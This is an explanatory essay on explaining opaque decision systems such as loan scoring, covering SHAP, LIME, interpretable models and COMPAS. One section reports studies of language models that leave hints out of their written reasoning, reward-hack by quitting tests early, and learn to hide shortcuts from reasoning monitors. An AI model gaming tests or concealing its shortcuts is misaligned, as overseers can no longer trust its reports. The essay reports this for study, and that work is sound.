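| Income first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Record first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The explanation is 0.5 and 0.5 under either rule. But if her income drops below £30,000, the strict rule declines her and the lenient rule still approves her. She can't tell from the Shapley values which would happen.

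A different baseline can separate the two rules. Suppose the comparison is with the average applicant, and half of all applicants meet each condition, independently of the other. Each condition then gets 0.375 under the strict rule and 0.125 under the lenient one. But the strict rule's values have changed from 0.5 to 0.375 even though the rule hasn't, so nobody can interpret the numbers without knowing the baseline. With more features, the problem returns. For 20 yes-or-no features, an explanation has 20 Shapley values and a baseline. Those 21 numbers can't specify a separate verdict for each of the 1,048,576 combinations of features, so a great many different rules must share the same explanation.

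For the lender's original weighted sum, 21 numbers are enough. If the features are independent, each Shapley value is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If the average number of missed payments is 0.5 and the weight is 0.4, an applicant with three missed payments gets a Shapley value of 0.4 × (3 − 0.5) = 1.0 for that feature. Shapley values lose information only when features interact, and those interactions also made the network hard to follow.

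Counterfactuals distinguish the strict rule from the lenient one. Under the strict rule, changing either condition reverses the approval, whereas under the lenient rule both have to change. An expert who suspects an interaction can test for it directly, and with two conditions, four runs of the model cover every combination. With 20 conditions, the expert can't easily try them all and needs a way to choose which to run. Shapley values and surrogates are quite good for that.

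SHAP's numbers are also estimates. An exact calculation for 20 features covers 1,048,576 sets of features, so KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version, uses a sample of them. It also has to fill in values for the features missing from each set. A common shortcut is to take these values from other applicants as if the features were independent. This can produce impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old who has spent 30 years in the same job, and the network's output for them affects the explanation of the real applicant's result.

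### Do the explanations match the model?

Early tests involved saliency maps, which highlight the pixels in an image that supposedly mattered to a network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the trained parameters of several image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed. Two simpler methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the test.

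In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images, so a network could only memorise the labels and did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the network had recognised it. Its maps also looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. People had judged these maps partly by whether they looked sensible, but a map that outlines a bird looks sensible regardless of what the network is doing.

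*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the task. In its tests on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation also passed. So failing one check doesn't make a method useless, though the warning about judging explanations by eye still holds.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 21 had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal where one explanation showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against.

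Krishna and colleagues then ran six explanation methods on several kinds of model. On a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the features for multiple defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on a set of 1,000 German loan applications with 20 features. When the researchers asked practitioners how they resolved such conflicts, 86 per cent of the responses were either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing.

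Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an input. If the lender's score levels off above £30,000, the gradient for someone earning £60,000 is zero, while her Shapley value for income may be large because a typical applicant earns much less. Both numbers are correct, but either is misleading if read as "how much income mattered". *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that the explanation methods agree more often. This would spare practitioners some confusion, but methods that agree can still be wrong.

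Researchers often test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model does, by altering the supposedly important features and checking whether the output changes accordingly. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) scores explanations this way, on a scale from −1 to 1. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports rank correlations for SHAP and LIME, averaged over groups of models that predict about equally well. On Californian house prices, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71. On wine quality, where the inputs are 11 correlated chemical measurements, they scored 0.29 and 0.31. Random explanations score about zero, so both methods capture something real about the models, but little on the wine data.

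These scores also have a weakness. Under the lenient loan rule, removing either condition alone changes nothing, so a test that removes one feature at a time would make the Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5 look unfaithful, although they correctly divide the credit for the approval.

A cleaner test uses a model whose workings are already known. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, trained on a health survey of 442,067 Americans to identify people who had had a heart attack. The model adds up separate curves for its features and some pairs of features, so the researchers could read off exactly how important each feature was overall. They then applied KernelSHAP and LIME to the model as if it were a black box.

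With 25 samples, KernelSHAP's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.724 with the true one, which means that it put about 86 per cent of pairs of features in the right order. With 500 samples the correlation rose to 0.870, or about 94 per cent of pairs. LIME stayed at around 0.626, or 81 per cent, however many samples it had. The overlap between LIME's top ten features and the true top ten works out at about six features. (The paper describes this as getting roughly half of them wrong, which is slightly harsh.)

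This setting favoured the methods, since the model was fairly simple and the test measured average importance across many people, not the reasons for one person's result. LIME did worst here but best on the house prices, so an expert can't just pick the method with the better record.

### Is an approximation a reason?

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, argue that post-hoc explanations would be flawed even if they were more accurate. They want explanations to guide people's actions, reveal the actual reasons for a decision and support judgments of blame, and they think post-hoc explanations often fail at all three. Such explanations are produced after the decision, and they are not unique, since another method or setting would give a different one. They are also "insincere-by-design", because the reasons don't come from the system that made the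 decision.

A loan officer who turned someone down on a hunch and then searched the file for a respectable reason would be doing something similar. The reason might be a good one, but it wouldn't be *why* the officer refused the loan. Babic and Cohen prefer models simple enough to read directly, and accept that these are sometimes less accurate.

The objection is strongest against surrogates. When the engineer tells the applicant that missed payments added 1.5 points each, he is describing LIME's weighted sum, which wasn't used to make the decision. The objection is weaker against a counterfactual. Although it is also produced after the decision and is only one of many possible counterfactuals, it describes how the real network behaves, and the engineer has checked it by running the network. It still doesn't show how the network arrived at the score.

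Approximations of a neural network are easier to defend as scientific models than as reasons. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare them to Newtonian physics, which engineers use every day, knowing that it fails at very small and very large scales. An expert who knows an approximation's limits can use it in the same way, and can answer "what if" questions with it within those limits. Presenting it to a layperson as an account of how the network works is misleading. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that researchers rarely test where their approximations break down, so at present even experts often don't know the limits that the comparison with physics depends on.

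People also need much less from an explanation when they are looking for mistakes. In the heart attack survey, for example, two of the 39 features were an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan, which people tend to have because of heart trouble. All ten models that Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested relied on them. Without these two features, the models' chance of ranking a random heart attack patient above a random other person fell from about 89 per cent to about 84. The researchers found this by removing the features, not by using an explanation method, but a crude ranking with a few errors in its top ten would probably also have had the earlier diagnosis near the top. Any cardiologist who saw it there would have asked why a screening tool used it.

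An explanation that looks fine is much weaker evidence. Krishna and colleagues cite work showing that LIME and SHAP can be manipulated. Both methods query a model with artificial variants of real cases, which are often odd enough for the model to detect. A dishonest lender could build a system that applies a discriminatory rule to real applicants and a harmless one to the variants, and the explanation would describe the harmless rule. Even with an honest lender, inspecting the explanation mostly catches obviously bad rules. Selbst and Barocas point out that intuition is little help with patterns that are merely strange.

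### Taking a language model apart

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the computation a network performs. If they fully succeeded, their explanation would answer Babic and Cohen's objection, because it would describe what the network did rather than what a substitute model would have done. Much of this research is on language models, which lenders and public agencies can also use to read letters, bank statements and case files.

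The obvious approach is to examine a network's units one at a time, but a single unit usually responds to a blend of unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity in one layer of the model as a combination of patterns from a very large dictionary. The training rewards it for reconstructing the original activity accurately while using only a few patterns at a time. Many of the resulting patterns turn out to have a recognisable meaning, such as "text about Texas". (Researchers call these patterns features too, but they are internal to the model and have nothing to do with input features such as income.)

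The next step is to trace which patterns activate which others on the way to an answer. Researchers call such a chain a circuit, and they can test it by steering, which means turning a pattern up or down and watching the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found patterns for Texas active on the way to the answer, Austin. When they replaced these with patterns for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is much better evidence than a circuit that merely looks plausible, because the researchers predicted the effect of an intervention and then observed it.

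Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account of the model's behaviour for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even these accounts capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The dictionary never reconstructs the model's activity perfectly, so some of the computation remains unexplained. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model attends to at each step, although this is often an important part of the explanation. Each circuit describes how the model handles a single prompt, so an auditor who understood why a model rejected one letter would have to start again with the next.

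If a dictionary has millions of patterns, nobody can steer them all, so a quick estimate of which ones matter would help. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested whether SHAP could provide one, by comparing its ratings of 116 patterns with what happened when the researchers steered the model. Rated and actual importance were weakly correlated, at 0.26 in one set-up and 0.28 in another. SHAP did not reliably indicate whether turning a pattern up would make the behaviour more or less likely. In the simpler set-up, the weights of an ordinary linear model predicted this direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

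Researchers can now identify parts of a language model's computation and show, by intervening on them, that they affect its output. They can't yet combine these parts to explain why a model treats applicants as it does.

### Reading what a language model writes before it answers

Suppose the lender gives the application to a language model, which writes a page of reasoning about income and debt and then recommends a refusal. This text seems to avoid part of Babic and Cohen's objection, because the same model writes the reasoning and makes the decision, and the reasoning comes first. The reasoning also becomes part of the model's input as it writes, so it can influence the answer.

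The written steps needn't be the only influence on the answer. The network computes each word with the same billions of parameters that nobody can follow, and information can get from the application to the answer without appearing in the text. In a small example, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining two calculations, one for the rough size of the total and one for its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. It gave this explanation after answering, but the example shows that a model's fluent account of how it reached an answer can come from its training texts and not from the calculation itself.

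Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested the reasoning that models write before they answer. The researchers put hints about the answer into questions. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was added, they knew the hint had made the difference and could check whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only about one time in four on average, according to a summary in Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). At the lender, the equivalent would be a page that discussed income and debt but left out the postcode that had tipped the decision.

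A model can easily use a hint without writing about it, but some tasks are too hard to do without writing anything down. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a Google DeepMind paper in which Emmons and colleagues found that written reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. In one experiment, models had to solve a difficult science problem while making their reasoning appear to be about a different subject. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both struggled to do this without being caught by a second model that was monitoring the text. This is reassuring for long, complicated problems, but a loan decision may not be one, since a model could probably reach a decision based on 20 facts without writing out any reasoning.

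The reasoning is imperfect but can still be very useful for catching misbehaviour, just as a partial account was enough to expose an error in the heart attack survey. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* studied reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that earns a good score in training without doing the task properly. A monitor that read the model's reasoning could be far more effective than one that saw only its actions and outputs, even if the monitor was a weaker model. In one trick, a model quit a set of software tests early so that they seemed to pass. Naru News reports that monitoring the actions alone caught 60 per cent of these cases, while also reading the reasoning caught 95 per cent.

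Penalising a model in training whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut risks teaching it to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes evidence of this risk from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate how training on the written reasoning affects a model, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, open mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

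Anyone judging the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was improving. The reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts at the end, so a monitor would have caught many of them. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. An auditor who wants to rely on a model's written reasoning therefore has to find out whether its developer trained the model on how that reasoning looked.

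## Does an accurate decision system have to be so complex?

The applicant's engineer has to work with approximations because the lender replaced a readable weighted sum with a neural network. The lender would argue that the network is more accurate. Hamilton Mann argues in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that some trade-off between explainability and performance is unavoidable, because a model simple enough to read is limited in how much information it can use. The statistician Leo Breiman took much the same view in 2001.

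A large family of models can always fit past data at least as well as a smaller family inside it, and a big enough network can imitate any weighted sum. But a lender wants to predict how future loans will turn out. If the network's extra flexibility only captures accidents in the old records, it will predict no better than the weighted sum on new applicants and may do worse.

### Rudin's case for readable models

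The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin says it is a myth that accurate models must be hard to interpret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, which are simple enough to read directly, instead of complex ones with explanations added afterwards. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as credit records. On such data, she says, neural networks and boosted trees (collections of decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones) often do no better than much simpler models.

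In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) draws some of her evidence from lending. She recounts a reply to Breiman by Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac. Hoadley found that all his models with between 27 and 36 features performed equally well on test data. His scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had built for the same data. Breiman thought this was an exception. In 2018 the company, by then called FICO, ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did just as well as black boxes, and that one she had co-developed won a prize.

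That model was additive, meaning it gave each feature its own curve and added up the results. The lender could use such a curve to make the score fall steeply as income rises to £30,000 and then level off, which a fixed weight can't do. Rudin thinks Breiman saw a trade-off because the simple models he compared with complex ones were too simple. They were straight lines and decision trees from a 1984 program that chose its questions one at a time and never searched for the best tree overall.

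This defence relies on a fairly loose definition of simplicity. An additive model of the lender's data would have 20 curves. The engineer could read off exactly how income affects the model's output, but he couldn't keep all 20 curves in his head. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that laypeople struggled with even eight weights.

Rudin also argues that readability can improve accuracy. She worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using records from as far back as the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. Power engineers could read the simpler models and comment on them, which exposed mistakes in the data. Correcting those mistakes helped more than changing the algorithm. Still, a 1 per cent gap, if real, would affect 1,000 of 100,000 loan decisions, so a lender shouldn't ignore it.

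Readable models also take more work to build. Someone has to decide what counts as readable in a given field, and finding the best model that meets that standard can be a hard computing problem. A company that charges for each prediction also has little reason to sell a rule that its customers could write down and apply themselves.

### Why a simple model is often among the good ones

Breiman himself supplied the idea behind Rudin's theoretical argument. He noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set is the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one:

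R = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε }

F is the family of models being considered, f* is the best of them, and ε is the tolerance. The analyst can set ε directly or as a percentage of the lowest error (*Interpretable Machine Learning*, 2021). If the lender's best model misclassifies 10 per cent of loans and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F that misclassifies 11 per cent or fewer.

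Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, show that under certain assumptions a large Rashomon set contains simpler models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a geometric version of the argument. All possible models can be pictured as points on a map, with similar models close together and a simple model within a kilometre of every point. The accurate models, which form the Rashomon set, occupy some region of the map. If a circle of one-kilometre radius fits inside that region, the simple model nearest the circle's centre is also in the region, and is therefore accurate. If four such circles fit without overlapping, the region contains at least four simple models. A long region too thin to fit such a circle might contain none.

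The region tends to be large when outcomes are noisy, meaning the features don't fully determine them. Suppose two applicants have the same 20 features, and one later falls ill and defaults. No model using only those features can tell the two apart. If one in ten people with that profile defaults, the best score a model can give either applicant is 10 per cent, and a network that does better on the old records has memorised who happened to fall ill. According to Rudin's 2025 paper, noise also makes complicated models perform worse on new data, so analysts choose simpler families, where a larger share of the models are about equally good.

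An accurate simple model is likely to exist under this argument, but it isn't guaranteed. The argument assumes that simple models are scattered densely enough for some to be accurate, which is less plausible for trees with two questions than for additive models with 20 curves. "Simple" in the mathematics can also mean something like a smoother curve, which isn't always easier for a person to read. The accurate models in the set may also give different decisions for some people, so choosing the most readable one can affect their outcomes.

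*Interpretable Machine Learning* reports a practical test in which the analyst runs many types of algorithm on the data. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large. The suggested algorithms include logistic regression, which is the lender's original weighted sum with its curve. If that does as well as the rest, the lender already has a simple model and doesn't need the theory. The test is more informative when only the complex models perform about equally well, because this suggests a better search for a simple one would be worth the effort.

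### Short rules against COMPAS

The best-known test of whether accuracy requires complexity concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its questionnaire has more than 130 items, and its owner keeps the formula secret. The news organisation ProPublica published COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, along with whether each was charged with a new crime within two years.

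Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used 6,907 of these records to search for a short list of if-then rules. Their program, CORELS, minimises

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.005, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point, which means misclassifying about 31 fewer of the 6,217 people in each training set. The program builds lists one rule at a time, and abandons an unfinished list once it can prove that no completion would beat the best list so far. It can therefore prove, without trying every list, that its final list is the best possible on the training data among lists built from the conditions it was given.

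One of the resulting lists predicts a new charge for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no new charge for everybody else. A judge could apply the list in a few seconds without a calculator.

Angelino and colleagues split the records into ten parts, built a list from nine of them, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. Dressel and Farid ran a separate comparison on the Broward data in 2018. They fitted a weighted sum to seven facts about each defendant, and also asked 400 people online to judge 50 defendants each from short descriptions. The table combines the two studies, using figures for the second from *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*

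| Study | Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Angelino and colleagues | Always predict no new charge | 54% |
| Angelino and colleagues | Short rule list | 66.5% |
| Angelino and colleagues | COMPAS | 66.0% |
| Dressel and Farid | Weighted sum of seven features | 66.6% |
| Dressel and Farid | COMPAS | 65.4% |
| Dressel and Farid | People recruited online | 62% |

The rule list's lead over COMPAS is far too small to be meaningful, since each method's accuracy typically varied by almost two points between tests. Dressel and Farid's weighted sum of only two features, age and number of previous convictions, performed almost identically to COMPAS. When Angelino and colleagues restricted CORELS to age and earlier offences, it produced the same list in all ten rounds. That list predicts a new charge for anyone with more than three earlier offences, and for anyone under 25 with two or three.

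In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues object that COMPAS also collects information on changeable risks, such as drug use and unemployment, and that relatively few of these count towards the risk score. Comparing two features with more than 130 therefore exaggerates the contrast. Their point also weakens one of Rudin's arguments. She notes that if clerks mistype 1 per cent of answers, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error (about 73 per cent for 130 answers). But many of those errors would be in answers that don't affect the score.

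A more serious limitation is that COMPAS isn't inscrutable. Rudin says that experts designed it by hand, and that its documentation suggests people could understand it if the owner published it. The comparison shows that secrecy and a long questionnaire didn't improve accuracy, but it provides little evidence about whether complexity would.

Angelino and colleagues' other results are better evidence on complexity. They ran eight more algorithms on the same records, including boosted trees and random forests (large groups of trees that vote), and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. The algorithms did differ when predicting which people stopped by New York police would be carrying a weapon. Boosted trees found more of the weapons than the rule list did, but also wrongly flagged more people. Logistic regression, a simple model, did the same, so complexity alone doesn't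 explain the differences.

Readable rules aren't necessarily fairer. The rule list wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones, as COMPAS did. But because the list uses only age, sex and criminal record, Angelino and colleagues could suggest why. The Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had 4.4 recorded crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. People can then argue about whether a court should use those facts.

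More recent work on tabular data also suggests that accuracy doesn't require a complex model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attributed the high accuracy in their heart attack survey to the giveaway features, not to the type of model. Rudin went further in a 2025 paper, arguing that very sparse models match black boxes on most noisy tabular problems. The paper supports this argument with examples rather than a benchmark, and even many examples wouldn't establish whether it holds for a particular lender's data. The lender can find out by building a good additive model and testing it against the network on loans that weren't used to develop either one.

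### Images, speech and text

Rudin's argument is weaker where outcomes aren't noisy. If a photograph contains a chair, the right label is always "chair", so more complex models can keep getting closer to perfect accuracy. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language. Speech recognition is probably similar, since a clear recording usually has one correct transcript.

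Images pose a further problem because a single pixel, unlike a person's income, means nothing on its own, so a short rule about pixels would be useless even if it were accurate. Rudin's alternative is a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a bird, it compares the head and throat with stored examples, such as a sparrow's head, then adds up the weighted similarities for each species. These comparisons are the model's actual calculation, not a later approximation of it. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on.

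This is a real improvement, but part of the decision is still unexplained because the network also learns what counts as similar. A birdwatcher can see that it matched two throats, but not what the match was based on, which might be the lighting.

A lender that reads letters and bank statements faces a mixture of the two problems. Repayment is a noisy outcome, but the evidence is text. The lender could have a language model extract facts such as income and job history, and enter them in a scorecard. The extraction would still be inscrutable, but a clerk could check each fact against the documents, and the scorecard would be readable. However, it would miss anything in the documents that nobody had thought to extract.

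If the language model makes the whole decision, Rudin's theory and the COMPAS results give the lender a reason to check whether a short rule could replace it, but they don't show that one could. If the model is actually basing its decision on 20 familiar facts, the outcome is as noisy as before, and a scorecard might do just as well.

### Is opacity a choice?

Some writers go further than Rudin and argue that opacity is a choice even when the model is complex. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) claims that calling a system inscrutable confuses the mechanics of a tool with the human decision to use it. Somebody set the lender's goals, chose a neural network and judged it good enough for real applicants. Outsiders can examine the reasons for those decisions even if they can't follow the network. They can ask what alternatives the lender considered, why it rejected them, and how it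 knows that the system works.

Kroll writes that a system can be understood through its design, meaning its goals, its requirements and the reasons for building it as it is, or through its behaviour, by measuring inputs, outputs and their consequences. An advertising company may be unable to say why a particular person saw a particular advert, but it knows whether its system makes money. An auditor could use similar measurements to find out whether the system discriminates.

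Kroll is persuasive about what outsiders can learn, but his conclusion that no system is wholly inscrutable depends partly on widening what "understand" means. He concedes that the mechanisms of machine-learning systems are generally difficult to understand, which is what inscrutability refers to here. He also says that the people in control of a system always judge it fit for its purpose, yet he describes organisations that simply apply learning methods to data without deciding what the results should capture. He calls this malpractice, and it may well be, but these organisations may not have the record of reasons that he wants to examine.

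Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that researchers have documented trade-offs between performance and explainability, but say that using a more explainable model may often reduce performance only slightly. They focus mainly on incentives. In a principal-agent problem, an agent is supposed to act for a principal but has interests of its own. Cofone and Strandburg treat those who build and use decision systems as agents of the public, to varying degrees. The lender chooses the algorithm, and therefore how opaque it is, and may benefit if nobody can check its work. For this reason, they don't think anyone should take the lender's claims about complexity at face value.

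One proposal is to start with an error profile, which shows how a system's mistakes are distributed. Suppose a lender wrongly declines 5 per cent of good borrowers in one group and 15 per cent in another. It can publish those figures without revealing its formula, and people can see that the gap needs explaining without understanding the system. Under this proposal, a disparity that strong would require the lender to disclose more unless it could show why it shouldn't.

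*The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (Cofone, 2026) applies the idea to nH Predict, a tool that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. A US Senate investigation found that the insurer's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after the tool came into use. According to a lawsuit, fewer than one in 500 patients appealed against a refusal, but those who did won about nine times in ten. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that nine tenths of all refusals were wrong. The success rate of appeals was still a clear warning, which the company could have seen in its own records without examining how the model worked.

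The case supports the claim that companies can disclose useful information about a complex tool. It doesn't show that opacity is *usually* a choice, because the dispute was about secrecy, over documents the company was withholding, rather than tool opacity.

### What error rates can't tell the applicant

Suppose the lender follows all this advice. It publishes its goals, its training data, its reasons for choosing a network, and error rates that are low and similar across groups. The applicant who scored 9.1 per cent reads everything and still doesn't know why the lender declined her. She can't tell whether it had her income wrong, or whether paying off a debt would help. The lender would give approved applicants the same documents, so the documents can't contain the reason for her result. Cofone accepts that engineers often can't say exactly why a specific input produced a specific output.

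A low error rate can also hide a bad rule. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. Tests on more images from the same hospitals could have made the network look accurate, because the word would have been just as informative there.

Kroll doesn't think the lack of individual reasons is a serious gap. He thinks policies should focus on a system's design and testing rather than on explaining each result, partly because a plausible explanation can make people trust a wrong answer. He also notes that explaining decisions one at a time can miss unfairness to a whole group. The nH Predict figures support this, since no single patient's explanation would have shown that refusals had doubled. But this is a reason to publish error rates as well as individual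 reasons, because error rates alone don't help someone who wants to contest one decision.

Whether the lender could have given her a reason depends on what other models it could have built. If an additive model predicts defaults as well as the network, the lender gave up the ability to explain her score without gaining accuracy. If no interpretable model comes close, as may be true for some systems that interpret scans or speech, the choice is between an opaque tool and a less accurate one. Outsiders rarely know which case applies, because organisations don't have to say what they tried. Rudin suggests requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. She also considers a stricter rule that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists, though she warns that applying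 it too broadly could drive companies away from useful work.

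## What if the rule can be read but makes no sense?

Suppose the lender takes Rudin's advice and replaces its neural network with a short scorecard that predicts defaults just as well. The lender now also buys data on applicants' shopping, and one line of the scorecard adds risk points for anyone who bought tinned pineapple in the past month. In the lender's records, 12 per cent of pineapple buyers defaulted, compared with 6 per cent of other borrowers. The gap was just as wide among loans not used to build the scorecard.

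The engineer can tell the applicant how many points she lost for buying tinned pineapple, but neither he nor anyone at the lender can explain what pineapple has to do with debt.

Selbst and Barocas call this non-intuitiveness, and better explanation methods can't fix it. Even a perfectly accurate method would only show that pineapple counted against her, which she already knows.

### Non-intuitive, unintuitive, counterintuitive

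Selbst and Barocas call a result *unintuitive* if people wouldn't expect it but easily understand it once someone explains it, *counterintuitive* if it is the opposite of what people expect, and *non-intuitive* if people can't reason about it intuitively at all. A doctor will be surprised to hear that asthma protects people from pneumonia, because doctors have views about asthma. Hardly anyone has a view about pineapple and debt, so the lender's rule doesn't contradict anything.

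Whether a rule makes sense depends partly on what the reader knows. One hospital model, described below, gave a lower risk of readmission to patients who had made between 100 and 200 outpatient visits in the past year. That may baffle a layperson, but a kidney specialist could easily explain it. A rule contributes to tool opacity only if experts cannot explain it.

Selbst and Barocas discuss a credit scorecard from around 1980, which they take from the legal scholar Winnie Taylor. It gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than 6 months, 30 points for 6 months to 1 year 5 months, and 27 points for 1 year 6 months to 3 years 5 months. Applicants couldn't get back to 39 points until they had stayed for seven and a half years. Anyone can look up how many points they would get, but it is hard to see why somebody who moved in last week should be a safer borrower than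 somebody who has been there for three years.

Perhaps a landlord had recently checked the newcomers' finances. That explanation sounds reasonable and took only a moment to invent, but there is no evidence for it.

### From describing a rule to judging it

People usually want an explanation so that they can judge a decision. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, notes that most research on explainable AI aims to help people assess whether an automated decision is justified. But to judge a rule they can read, people also need to know why it holds and whether that reason is an acceptable basis for a decision. Selbst and Barocas argue that people supply the missing reason by intuition, usually without noticing. They read the rule, think of a reason for it, and judge that reason.

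Their example is a neural network that told wolves from huskies in photographs. Researchers used LIME to find out which parts of the pictures mattered, and it highlighted the snow in the background. Most people immediately conclude that the network was faulty. To do so, they have to recognise snow, know that snow isn't part of a wolf, and guess that photographers tend to find wolves in snowy places. They have to supply all of this themselves, because LIME only marked an area of the picture.

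Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing about this study, they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow and had to look it up. They would have found the story convincing whichever animal it was.

In a similar case involving job applicants, employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer tended to stay longer in their jobs. An executive at the company involved suggested that these people make active choices instead of accepting the default. If the result had gone the other way, he could have said that people who are dissatisfied with the standard browser are also more likely to leave a dull job.

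Intuition helps people judge a rule because they know things about the world that are missing from the model's training data. They can reject an obviously bad rule that has passed every statistical test. But intuition can also lead them to reject a sound rule because it is unfamiliar, or to accept a false one because it fits what they already believed.

When people can't tell intuitively whether a rule makes sense, as with the pineapple rule, they fall back on a default. The technical researchers whom Selbst and Barocas discuss would keep a rule unless it looks wrong. Some legal scholars would do the reverse when a model disadvantages a legally protected group. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich imagine an employer whose model selects people by their taste in music. If the employer can't explain why musical taste should matter, they would presume that it is a stand-in for membership of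 the protected group.

Selbst and Barocas write that musical taste might reflect some unmeasured trait that also affects how well people work. Accepting or rejecting a rule based on musical taste by default would decide the matter without anyone learning more about music or work.

Sometimes an expert can do better by searching for the missing link. The applicant's engineer could ask the lender to add postcodes to the model. If the pineapple points fall to zero, the rule was probably standing in for where people shop. That would explain the rule but might also make it less acceptable, since postcodes often track ethnicity. If the points don't shrink, he can try household size or age. He may never find the link, because it may be something nobody recorded.

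### Would causal rules make more sense?

Selbst and Barocas think people object to rules like this one because the correlations behind them don't fit a familiar story. People readily accept correlations that do, such as the one between missed payments and default. In their view, the common complaint that these rules rest on "mere correlation", and that lenders should use only the causes of default, misidentifies the problem, because real causes can be just as strange.

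Suppose the lender assigned repayment dates at random, and borrowers whose payments were due on the 11th defaulted less than those whose payments were due on the 9th or the 13th. If the result held up in repeated trials, the random assignment would mean that the date was a cause of default. It would still be as hard to explain as the pineapple. Selbst and Barocas point out that a person's mood, sleep and meals can all affect what they do, so an accurate causal account of human behaviour could easily be too complicated to understand intuitively.

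They also say that the only advantage of causal models in such cases would be more reliable predictions, but this understates the value of knowing causes. Someone who knows the cause of an outcome can predict what will happen if they intervene, which they can't safely do from a correlation. The lender might not care much about this distinction, but in a hospital patients' lives can depend on it.

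### Asthma and pneumonia

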